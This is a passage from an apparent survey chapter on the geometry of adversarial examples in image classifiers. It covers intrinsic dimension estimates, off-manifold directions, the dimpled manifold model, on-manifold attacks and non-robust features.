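Another weaker form of the manifold hypothesis is that the data lie near a manifold but not exactly on it. This is more realistic, if only because camera noise can shift a photograph slightly in any direction, including off the manifold. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the probability of ImageNet images. They found that the number of local dimensions varies substantially with an image's content, which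 they contrast with the usual assumption of a low-dimensional manifold.

The manifold hypothesis describes neighbouring pixels better than whole scenes. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites a finding that 3 by 3 pixel patches of natural images lie near a two-dimensional manifold, but points out that the hypothesis cannot hold for values that vary independently. Distant parts of a photograph may be nearly independent, in which case their dimensions add up.

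### Turning distances into a dimension

Nobody can count the factors behind a photograph directly, so researchers infer the dimension from distances between data points. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use only each point's two nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ and r₂. Imagine a ball around the point that just reaches the second neighbour. If the data have roughly constant density there, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour is more than m times closer than the second is

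P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m^(−d), which gives d = −ln P / ln m.

Suppose that for 24% of the images in a collection, the second-nearest neighbour is more than 1.1 times as far away as the nearest. The dimension is then −ln 0.24 / ln 1.1, or about 15. In two dimensions the share would be 83%, and in 32 dimensions it would be 5%. Facco and colleagues fit a line through the results for all the observed ratios, leaving out the largest tenth because they make the fit unstable. On 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube, with opposite faces joined to remove the edges, the method gave 13.91. A related method, the maximum-likelihood estimator, uses k neighbours instead of two. It divides the distance to the k-th neighbour by the distance to each closer one, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the inverse of that average.

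Both methods underestimate the dimension when the sample is small relative to it. With N points in d dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks only as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes four times as many points in two dimensions but about a billion times as many in thirty. In a realistic sample of high-dimensional data, a point's nearest neighbours are far away, and a ball large enough to reach them extends past the edge of the data. Enlarging the ball then adds fewer points than the formula predicts, which makes the dimension look lower. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that this error grows drastically with the true dimension.

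Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. When Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 further directions to points on a plane, a sample of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2. Larger samples gave higher estimates because neighbouring points were then close enough together for the noise to matter. They therefore repeat the estimate on samples of different sizes and look for a range where it stays constant. For handwritten 2s from MNIST, it levelled off at 13.4. The same problem occurs in real images. In the video frames of *3L-D* (2026), the estimated dimension rose as the light was progressively dimmed, even though noise was destroying the content of the scenes.

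### Estimates for images

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies the maximum-likelihood estimator to seven image collections. Its estimates for ImageNet range from 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on the number of neighbours used, although each image has 150,528 raw values. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) uses the two-neighbour method and reports about 15 dimensions for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. The table compares these estimates with those from other methods, including local PCA, which counts the directions of large variation in each neighbourhood.

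| Method | MNIST (784 values) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, 3 to 20 neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | 7–13 | 13–26 |
| Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours (Haldar and colleagues) | 13.36 | 27.66 |
| Two neighbours (Haldar and colleagues) | 14.90 | 31.65 |
| Two neighbours (Pope and colleagues) | 15 | 11 |
| Local PCA (Haldar and colleagues) | 38 | 9 |
| GeoMLE, a correction for curvature and uneven density (Pope and colleagues) | 25 | 96 |
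| Distances along a neighbour graph (Pope and colleagues) | 7 | 7 |

Every estimate is below 5% of the number of raw values, but the estimates vary widely. Some methods give photographs more dimensions than digits, and others do not. Even the same method can give different results, as the two-neighbour method gave CIFAR-10 either 11 or 32 dimensions depending on who ran it.

Pope and colleagues chose maximum likelihood after testing the methods on images whose dimension they could limit. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, and fixed all but a few, so the dimension of the pictures could not exceed the count of free numbers. With 10 free numbers and pictures of basenji dogs, the maximum-likelihood estimates settled around 10, while the other methods' estimates were far off.

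The same test also shows that maximum likelihood underestimates higher dimensions. With 10,000 pictures and ten neighbours, the estimate was 18 when the generator had 16 free numbers, 27 when it had 32, and 32 when it had either 64 or 128. The generator may not fully use all 128 numbers, but a second experiment also suggests that the estimates are too low. Pope and colleagues added noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, and the estimate rose to at most 197. A figure of about 30 for photographs is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a measurement. The true dimension could be several times higher and still be a small fraction of 3,072.

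### Dimension and the number of examples needed

Pope and colleagues also used BigGAN to test whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, all at 32 by 32 pixels. They then trained networks to tell the breeds apart on increasingly large sets of pictures, and tested them on 1,700 new ones. The more free numbers the pictures had, the more training pictures a network needed to reach a given error rate.

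When they instead kept 128 free numbers and varied the picture width from 16 to 256 pixels, the number of pictures needed hardly changed. The resizing only copied or dropped pixels, so the result is weak evidence about the value of real extra detail. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment on enlarged digits, by contrast, copied pixels made ordinary networks much more fragile. Extra coordinates can apparently make a network easier to fool without affecting generalization.

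Real images followed the pattern less closely. Pope and colleagues trained networks on pairs of classes from MNIST, a house-number dataset, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all at the same resolution. The number of examples needed mostly rose with estimated dimension, but the order of the datasets sometimes changed when training sets were small, and the house-number dataset and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their dimensions suggested. The researchers concluded that dimension matters, but that other properties of the data do too.

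Even thirty dimensions would be too many for a learner that only copied the label of the nearest training image, because doubling the training set would bring the nearest image only about 2% closer. Networks reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 training images, so they must also use some regularity in how labels depend on images.

### The falling power spectrum

Natural images have another kind of regularity, which does not require them to lie on a manifold. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes, and its power spectrum gives the strength of the waves at each spatial frequency f. According to *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018), the power in natural images falls roughly as 1/f². In an image 32 pixels wide, the finest waves have 16 times the frequency of the broadest, so their power is about 256 times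 lower and their typical amplitude 16 times smaller.

Random noise can have exactly the same spectrum as photographs. It varies at least a little in all 3,072 directions, so it has full dimension, and it looks like clouds instead of objects. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) compares this noise with photographs using filters that respond to edges of a given orientation. In small regions of a photograph that contain a clear edge or texture, the responses of different filters rise and fall together, so they have few dimensions. This pattern disappears in the noise, so it comes from how the waves line up to form edges, which the spectrum does not measure.

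Neighbour methods could give a low dimension estimate even for data that don't lie on a manifold. They mostly count directions in which the data vary by more than the distance between neighbours, and there are few such directions when the spectrum falls steeply. For small perturbations, it may matter little whether the data have a manifold or only a steeply falling spectrum, since in both cases there are many directions in which natural images hardly vary.

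### Natural and medical images

Dimension does not depend on labels, but the difficulty of a classification task does. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, therefore add a second property, label sharpness, which measures how similar two images can be while having different labels. For a task with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, it is

K = max over pairs of |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

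the inverse of the smallest distance between images of different classes. They estimated K from 1,000 images at a time. It was about 2.5 times as high for radiology images as for natural ones. A small tumour can change the label of a breast scan but barely changes the picture, whereas a ship and a cat differ almost everywhere.

One scaling law combines intrinsic dimension d and sharpness K. It says that the test loss of a network that fits all N of its training images grows no faster than K·N^(−1/d). The law was tested by training six network designs on seven medical and four natural image collections, using 500 to 1,750 images at a time. Among both the medical and the natural collections, the loss usually rose with intrinsic dimension. At similar dimensions and training set sizes, networks did much worse on medical images, as the higher sharpness of those images would predict.

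Label sharpness was also related to fragility. Konz and Mazurowski attacked each network with Goodfellow and colleagues' single gradient-sign step and measured how much the loss rose. At a budget of 1/255, the correlation between this rise and K was between 0.47 and 0.77, depending on the network. At 8/255, it fell to between 0.18 and 0.58. With only eleven datasets in two distinct groups, any other difference between medical and natural images could produce much of this correlation. Konz and Mazurowski say they cannot establish that sharpness causes the difference in generalization.

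Their theory of the link also has a gap. They prove that a network's guaranteed resistance to small changes scales as 1/K, provided that its output changes no faster than the true labels do. The training data can enforce this limit only between natural images, and adversarial examples are not natural images. If the limit held in every direction, networks would withstand changes comparable to the distance between classes, far larger than the changes ordinary networks withstand. So label sharpness may explain why networks are more fragile on some tasks than on others, but not why they fail after changes much smaller than the distance between classes.

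### Token embeddings and language

Text is made of discrete symbols, which can't be changed slightly the way pixel values can. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its first layer replaces each token with a learned list of numbers called an embedding. For text, researchers usually apply the manifold hypothesis to these embeddings or to later layers of the model.

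In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the token embeddings of four open models lie on a smooth manifold. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a distance r. On a smooth manifold, the logarithm of this count rises linearly with the logarithm of r, and the slope is the dimension, so a significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested for a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall as r grows but may not rise. A fibre bundle could describe data that spread in many directions at short distances but in only a few at long distances.

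| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Tokens that fail the bundle test (short / long range) | Median dimension (short / long range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test. That is enough to reject a single smooth manifold, since it cannot have exceptions, but passing the test does not show that the other tokens lie on a smooth manifold. The estimated dimension also varies widely between tokens, which a union of manifolds would allow. A failure can mean that the surface is smooth but bends very sharply. The test is valid only at distances over which the surface bends little, and Robinson and colleagues had to judge those distances by eye.

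Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, cite these results as their reason for adopting a weaker, local hypothesis. They assume that the embeddings of any sufficiently small group of tokens with related meanings lie near a smooth manifold or a small union of manifolds. They do not test this assumption, but it is enough for their calculations, which approximate the manifold near one point.

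Schulte and Rügamer make the more basic objection that the set of all texts up to a given length has dimension zero, because a finite vocabulary can form only finitely many such texts. The set remains finite however many layers process it. They do not extend this argument to images, whose pixel values stand for continuous quantities. For both images and text, they prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in standard networks. Yet the usual estimates of dimension do rise in the early layers, including in the three language models they tested on 10,000 passages. They found that these estimates closely follow how evenly the variation is spread over different directions, and suggest reading them as a measure of that evenness.

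The geometry of embeddings depends on the model as well as the language. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies, but different tokens fail the bundle test in each, so training must account for at least part of the irregularity. Bernas and colleagues found that in two families of models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less during later training than those of rare tokens, so the embeddings partly reflect how often each token occurs in the training text. Some irregularities may still come from language. Several of the tokens that failed the bundle test, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, and Robinson and colleagues leave both explanations open.

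None of these tests measures the structure of language, which is largely a matter of which word sequences occur and what they mean. A writer can change a text only by replacing, adding or removing whole characters, whereas a tiny change to an embedding can produce a point that corresponds to no token.

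## What networks do in directions the data do not vary

A tiny change to a photograph can produce an image that no camera would record, and training does little to determine how a network responds to such an image. In the simplest case, MNIST digits, the corner pixels are black (value 0) in every training image. Each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so the weights on these pixels stay at their random starting values. They don't affect accuracy on test images, which are black in the same places. But if an attacker slightly brightens the corners, these random weights affect the network's output.

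The same holds for any direction in which the training images have no component, including directions that combine many pixels. A dataset's codimension is the number of dimensions it leaves unused, or its ambient dimension minus its intrinsic dimension. If CIFAR-10 images vary in about 30 ways locally, their codimension is about 3,040. Directions in which natural data hardly vary are called off-manifold directions, and several theories of adversarial examples start from their large number.

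### Weights that training leaves alone

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out how much the untouched weights matter. They assume that the data lie in a flat subspace, with ℓ of the d input dimensions perpendicular to it. Their network has m hidden units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive. For an input that activates k of these units, they prove that the perpendicular part of the network's gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

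√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the units are active and 3,042 of 3,072 dimensions are perpendicular to the data, a step of length 1 in the steepest perpendicular direction changes the output by about 0.5 or more, as long as the same units stay active. Outputs are usually small because the loss flattens exponentially once an example is on the correct side, and training nearly stops. An image whose 3,072 values are each about 1 in size has a length of about 55, so a change a few units in length can cancel the output while altering the image relatively little.

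Melamed and colleagues also prove that such a perpendicular change reverses the label, and that the same direction works for every input. This matches the universal perturbations found in image networks. However, the proof applies only when there are far more perpendicular dimensions than hidden units. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this restriction as a limitation of their technique, and their bound on the gradient does not depend on it.

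If leftover starting weights cause the fragility, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues tested this with a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights moved the decision boundary farther from the digits in the perpendicular directions and hardly changed its distance within the 32 directions.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a similar effect because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, the untouched weights fall to about a seventy-eighth of their starting size in 87,000 steps, small enough for the robustness guarantee that Melamed and colleagues derive. Many ordinary training runs on CIFAR-10 use similar settings for about that long and still produce fragile networks, so the untouched weights are unlikely to be the main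 cause of their fragility.

### Covering the surface but not its surroundings

Real data surfaces are curved, and a learner could try to control its behaviour near them by training on perturbed examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much of the surroundings this covers. They consider the tube of all points within a distance ε of a k-dimensional data surface. Suppose a learner is guaranteed to be right only within ε of each of its N training examples. In d dimensions, the balls around the examples fill a share of the tube that is at most about

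(2π / (d − k))^(k/2) · ε^k N / V,

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface. This share goes to zero as the codimension d − k grows. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches the edge only directly above its centre.

For example, a grid of 225 examples is enough to put every point of a flat square 20 units wide within a distance of 1 of an example. A learner that is right throughout the ball of radius 1 around each example is therefore right on the whole square. But these balls fill at most 3.5% of the surrounding tube in 100 dimensions, and 0.35% in 1,000. The share falls much faster for surfaces with more dimensions, and for a 30-dimensional surface it falls in inverse proportion to the fifteenth power of the codimension. Good accuracy on the surface therefore takes far fewer examples than good accuracy in the tube. Khoury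 and Hadfield-Menell see this as the reason deep learning works well despite its fragility.

One test of the effect of codimension used two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, plus extra coordinates that were always zero. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to fool as more of these coordinates were added, even though the coordinates contain no information. In a similar test with two parallel planes, networks adversarially trained against changes of up to size 1 could still be fooled by smaller ones, and the changes needed shrank as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

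A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, remained almost perfectly robust on the same data. If a change z is perpendicular to the plane that contains all the examples xᵢ, then

‖x + z − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖z‖².

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, moving an input in a direction in which the data do not vary adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training example, so the closest example stays the closest. High codimension therefore makes fragility possible, but behaviour in these directions varies between learners. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are still impractical for photographs, which have too few close matches.

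Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that adversarial changes were nearly perpendicular to the circles. In codimension 500, 93% were within 10 degrees of perpendicular. More than 99.9% of random directions in that space are also that close to perpendicular, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The direction from one circle to the other is also perpendicular to both, so a change can be perpendicular without involving any of the added coordinates.

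### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) compare natural images to points on a tabletop, with pictures of cats and of guacamole in different places. In their model, the decision boundary is like a flexible sheet lying close to the tabletop, rather than a wall standing between the two groups. Training first brings the sheet close to the whole tabletop, in a short clinging phase. In a longer dimpling phase, the sheet then bends slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole. Every picture ends up on the correct side of the sheet, but a tiny vertical move takes it across.

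Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours a decision boundary that stays close to the data manifold, with shallow dimples around the training examples, because most corrections push the boundary perpendicular to the manifold. If the network's output changes steeply in that direction, shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes, and they are easier to learn than sharp bends. This is an intuitive argument, not a proof. It would explain why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise, since the perpendicular direction has nothing to do with the target class's appearance. It also suggests that adversarial training deepens the dimples. The shortest path across the boundary then runs partly along the manifold, so the changes that fool robust networks should look more like the target class.

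In two small experiments, with data on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions, the boundary visibly went through both phases. Nobody can plot the boundary for photographs, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from CIFAR-10 test images while training a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The distance dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the distance was already small at the start, and a boundary with a different shape could approach the images in the same way.

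They then used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into fewer numbers and reconstructs them, to approximate the image surface. This let them split an adversarial change into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough on its own to change the label. The part along the surface was small and had little effect on the label, but it made visual sense. For instance, when the attack was meant to turn a plane into a ship, this part coloured the ground beneath the plane blue, like the sea.

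An attack confined to the surface needed a much larger change than an unrestricted one. But the confined attack also has far fewer directions to combine, which requires a larger change even in the linear account. The result therefore does not show that the network is less sensitive in each direction along the surface.

Shamir and colleagues do not settle why adversarial examples transfer between networks, though they suspect that networks share the shape of the image surface. They also use the model to reinterpret an experiment in which a network learned to classify ordinary images after training only on mislabelled adversarial examples.

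### Does the fragility survive full training?

The leftover weights in the theory of Melamed and colleagues matter only if training stops early. Haldar and colleagues point out that with unlimited training, the weights that reduce the loss keep growing, so weights that never change become negligible in comparison. The network approaches a maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In this limit, directions absent from the data have no influence.

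Haldar and colleagues prove that a fully trained network can still be fragile if the data do differ slightly in off-manifold directions. In their model, the data form clusters, each with one label. Each cluster varies in d dimensions of a larger space with D dimensions, and it also has its own small random shift, which is spread over all D coordinates. The fully trained network classifies new points correctly with high probability. Yet if g = D − d and the shift has a typical size of τ per coordinate, an off-manifold change can reverse the label without altering any coordinate by more than about

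d √(2 log 2g) / (cgτ),

where c is the share of clusters that have the less common label. If τ² is close to d/D, the largest size the theorem allows, this falls roughly as 1/√g. The change needed per coordinate therefore approaches zero as the dimension gap g grows, but its L2 length levels off.

The simplest version of this effect needs only two training examples, x with label +1 and −x with label −1. Let x have one coordinate equal to 1 and g further coordinates equal to t, with gt² = 1. The small coordinates together then contribute as much to the squared length of x as the large one does. The maximum-margin classifier weights each coordinate in proportion to its value in x and takes the sign of the total. For x itself, the total is

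1·1 + g·t·t = 2,

so the classifier is right on both examples. If an attacker lowers every coordinate by ε, the total falls by ε(1 + gt). The label flips when ε reaches

2 / (1 + gt).

| Small coordinates g | Size of each, t | Change per coordinate that flips the label | L2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

A classifier that used only the large coordinate would also label both examples correctly, and flipping its label would take a change of 1 in that coordinate. But each example would be only 1 from its boundary in L2 distance, so maximising the L2 margin favours the other classifier, which is far more fragile to small changes in every coordinate.

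Each small coordinate also predicts the label, since it is positive for one class and negative for the other. Together the small coordinates form a non-robust feature, a function of the input that predicts the label on natural data but that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. The attack above reverses this feature by moving each of the 10,000 small coordinates from 0.01 to about −0.01. If these coordinates were zero in both examples, the maximum-margin classifier would ignore them, and flipping its label would take a change of 1. In this example, the explanations based on geometry and on non-robust features describe the same thing. Shamir and colleagues also call the two accounts complementary and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features.

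Haldar and colleagues accept that leftover weights may matter in practice, because real training always stops, but they deny that these weights are the main cause of fragility. Smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly on their simulated clusters. The larger improvements that Melamed and colleagues found are consistent with this, because their data did not vary at all outside the subspace, which left leftover weights as the only source of off-manifold fragility. Photographs vary at least a little in every direction. The theorem of Haldar and colleagues is the better guide to them if some of this slight variation predicts the label.

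Their experiments do not settle whether it does. In one, they added a grey border to MNIST digits, which raised the pixel count from 784 to 1,156 or more and left the distances between digits unchanged. Networks became easier to fool as the border grew. But the border is identical in every image, unlike the shifts in the theorem, so it cannot predict the label. In another, they classified photographs of dogs and churches at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30 while fragility rose with resolution. That fits the theorem, although sharper photographs may also contain more fine detail that predicts the label.

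The theorem's assumptions are also far from real image collections. With an intrinsic dimension of 30, they allow at most three clusters, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) showed in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that a network can fail even when an attacker stays on the data surface, so off-manifold directions are not the only source of fragility. They built a dataset whose surface they knew exactly by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, then searched for errors by changing only the settings of these transformations. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the surface with generative networks. In every dataset they found on-manifold adversarial examples, which a network misclassifies although the original label is still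 the most likely one. One on-manifold change, for example, removed the tail of a handwritten 8.

These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, which left the surface almost perpendicularly. When Stutz and colleagues projected the ordinary adversarial letters back onto the surface, they nearly always recovered the original image.

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, because they are inputs that the data distribution could produce and that the network gets wrong. Training on them improved accuracy on new images. But when they varied the number of training images between 250 and 40,000, the networks that generalized better were not more robust to ordinary adversarial examples. On this view, the two kinds of failure have different causes and need different remedies.

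The reply explains what on-manifold errors are, but not why they can be so close to correctly classified inputs. Gilmer and colleagues used a two-sphere task to show that such errors can lie close to ordinary points even when the network makes no errors on a very large test set.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks are often the stronger kind. Their first method changes the internal code from which a generative network produces an image, so the result should stay near the data surface. The table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks against this attack and against an ordinary attack on pixel values with a budget of 8/255.

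| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On generative attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, which supports the view of Stutz and colleagues that the two are separate problems. But the table does not show which kind is stronger, because the budget for the generative attack limits how much the code can change, not how much the picture can. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the picture can change a lot.

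In their second method, they found the directions in which each class's images vary most and least, then confined an L2 attack to the top 500 or the bottom 500. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy against attacks in the top directions, 22% against attacks in the bottom ones, and 5.27% against unrestricted attacks. This comparison is fairer than the one by Shamir and colleagues because both attacks can combine the same number of directions.

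The top 500 directions only roughly approximate the data surface. They span a flat space with many times the estimated intrinsic dimension of photographs, and Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions contain 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Still, the result makes it doubtful that networks are especially sensitive to changes along each off-manifold direction. Networks appear to be somewhat more sensitive along the directions where images vary most, and off-manifold directions may dominate ordinary attacks mainly because there are thousands of them. The 22% figure also confirms that training does not make the network ignore directions in which its images hardly vary.

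### How much of image space a network assigns to one class

Attacks test a network's behaviour close to natural images. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", which they define as the set of all possible images that the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence until it passes 90%.

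They measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal directions of the samples, the ratio is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

The ratio equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and D if they vary equally in all of them. For samples from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which look like noise, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The two-neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions for the network's samples and about 20 for natural images.

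Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class region fills so much of image space that every image is close to all of them, which would explain adversarial examples. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the most robust networks, the dimension, measured by participation ratio, fell to about 250. A few classes in these networks had even lower ratios, such as 80 for deer, and some samples from these classes were recognisable as animals. The pattern was not strict, since a network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016.

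#### Does the noisy start inflate the estimate?

Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum. A million noise samples, the number used for the CIFAR-10 estimates, would give a ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's ratio of 3,060 is almost exactly what one would expect if the search had barely changed the starting images. The same is true for ImageNet, where a million noise samples would give about 131,000 and the reported figure for an ordinary network is just over 130,000. These numbers show that almost any noise image lies close to one the network confidently classifies as "cat", but they do not measure the shape of the whole class region.

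When Salvatore and colleagues added more CIFAR-10 samples, the participation ratio levelled off. The two-neighbour estimates kept rising, but the order of the networks stayed the same. The researchers also tested CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions, by replacing a real description with a string of random letters. The estimated dimension was about the same, so the description's meaning is not the source of the high dimension. However, one would also expect this result if the starting noise determined the estimate.

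In the most relevant check, the researchers started from natural images instead of noise. The distance to a class region was slightly smaller, and the distances from the two starting points were strongly correlated across networks. This supports using noise to compare distances, but they did not report the dimension of samples that started from natural images.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with two of the same researchers, estimated dimension from natural starting points. They took a training image from another class, allowed it to change only along random directions, and found the smallest number of directions, n, needed to reach at least 50% confidence in the target class. Two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space around them, so a class region that can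 be reached this way in 3,072 dimensions has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − n. For an ordinary network, fewer than 72 directions were enough for every CIFAR-10 class, which puts the estimated dimension above 3,000. The high dimension is therefore not just a product of the noisy start.

The comparison with natural images is still uneven, because people also recognise cats in slightly noisy photographs, cartoons and pictures with the wrong colours. The set of images that people accept as cats is therefore larger than the set of natural cat photographs. Nobody has measured the dimension of this larger set, but it is surely far lower than the dimension of the network's set, since people do not see cats in random noise. The gap may still be smaller than the one between 10 and 3,060.

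#### Correlation and cause

The link between dimension and robustness may partly result from how Salvatore and colleagues collect their samples. In a fragile network, a tiny change to a noise image is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the samples stay as spread out as the noise. In a robust network, the search has to change the image much more, and these larger changes give the samples a common structure that lowers the participation ratio. Robustness would then cause the low ratio rather than result from it, though adversarial training could also cause both.

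To support the causal claim, Salvatore and colleagues calculate the expected squared distance from a random point to a randomly placed ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the full 3,072, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but a standard attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves the point an L2 distance of only about 1.7. In this calculation, high dimension brings the ellipsoid closer, but not close enough for the attack to reach it.

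The correlation also has the opposite sign in the earlier study. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption, such as blur. The dimension rose as they increased the training set from 250 to 50,000 images, and it was lower when they trained on random labels, which rule out generalization. The two studies do not contradict each other, because resistance to random corruption differs from resistance to an attacker. But they show that a large class region can accompany good generalization as well as adversarial fragility. Shrinking the class regions without adversarial training and measuring whether robust accuracy rises would test the causal claim directly. None of the 18 networks was trained with the goal of shrinking these regions.

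## Predictive features that a tiny change can reverse

An attacker can exploit the many directions in which photographs hardly vary, but the existence of these directions does not explain why networks trained on natural images respond to such small changes. Haldar and colleagues theorize that networks respond because the slight variation in these directions helps to predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that natural images contain many patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, but the patterns also make the networks fragile. If this is right, generalization and fragility have a common cause in the data.

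### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label,

ρ = average of y·f(x).

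A feature is useful if ρ is positive. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made each term as low as the perturbation budget allows:

γ = average of [ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ].

A useful feature is robust if γ is positive and non-robust if γ is negative. A negative γ means that under attack the feature points to the wrong class on average.

Two examples show the difference between robust and non-robust features. Suppose the average brightness of images has a standard deviation of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can shift the average by 0.031, or 0.26 standard deviations, so brightness is a robust feature if its correlation with the label is above 0.26. The strength of a fine chequerboard pattern can be measured by reversing the sign of every other pixel value and taking the average. If this feature has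 a standard deviation of 0.01, the same attacker can shift it by 3.1 standard deviations. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the feature is non-robust however well it predicts the label.

Nothing in ordinary training favours brightness over the chequerboard. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and takes the sign of the total. With the simplest loss, each feature lowers the loss by its weight times its usefulness ρ, regardless of its robust usefulness γ. The loss also takes no account of whether people would find ears and tails more natural evidence for "cat" than a faint texture. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, so robust usefulness does affect it.

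*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes an artificial test in which a small model had to represent a set of features, 70 of which were non-robust by design. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every setting tested, whereas ordinary training dropped none at some settings.

### Four hundred weak clues and one strong one

Many weak clues can together predict a label better than one strong clue. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task based on this fact. Each input contains one strong clue, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also contains d weak clues, each equal to ηy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

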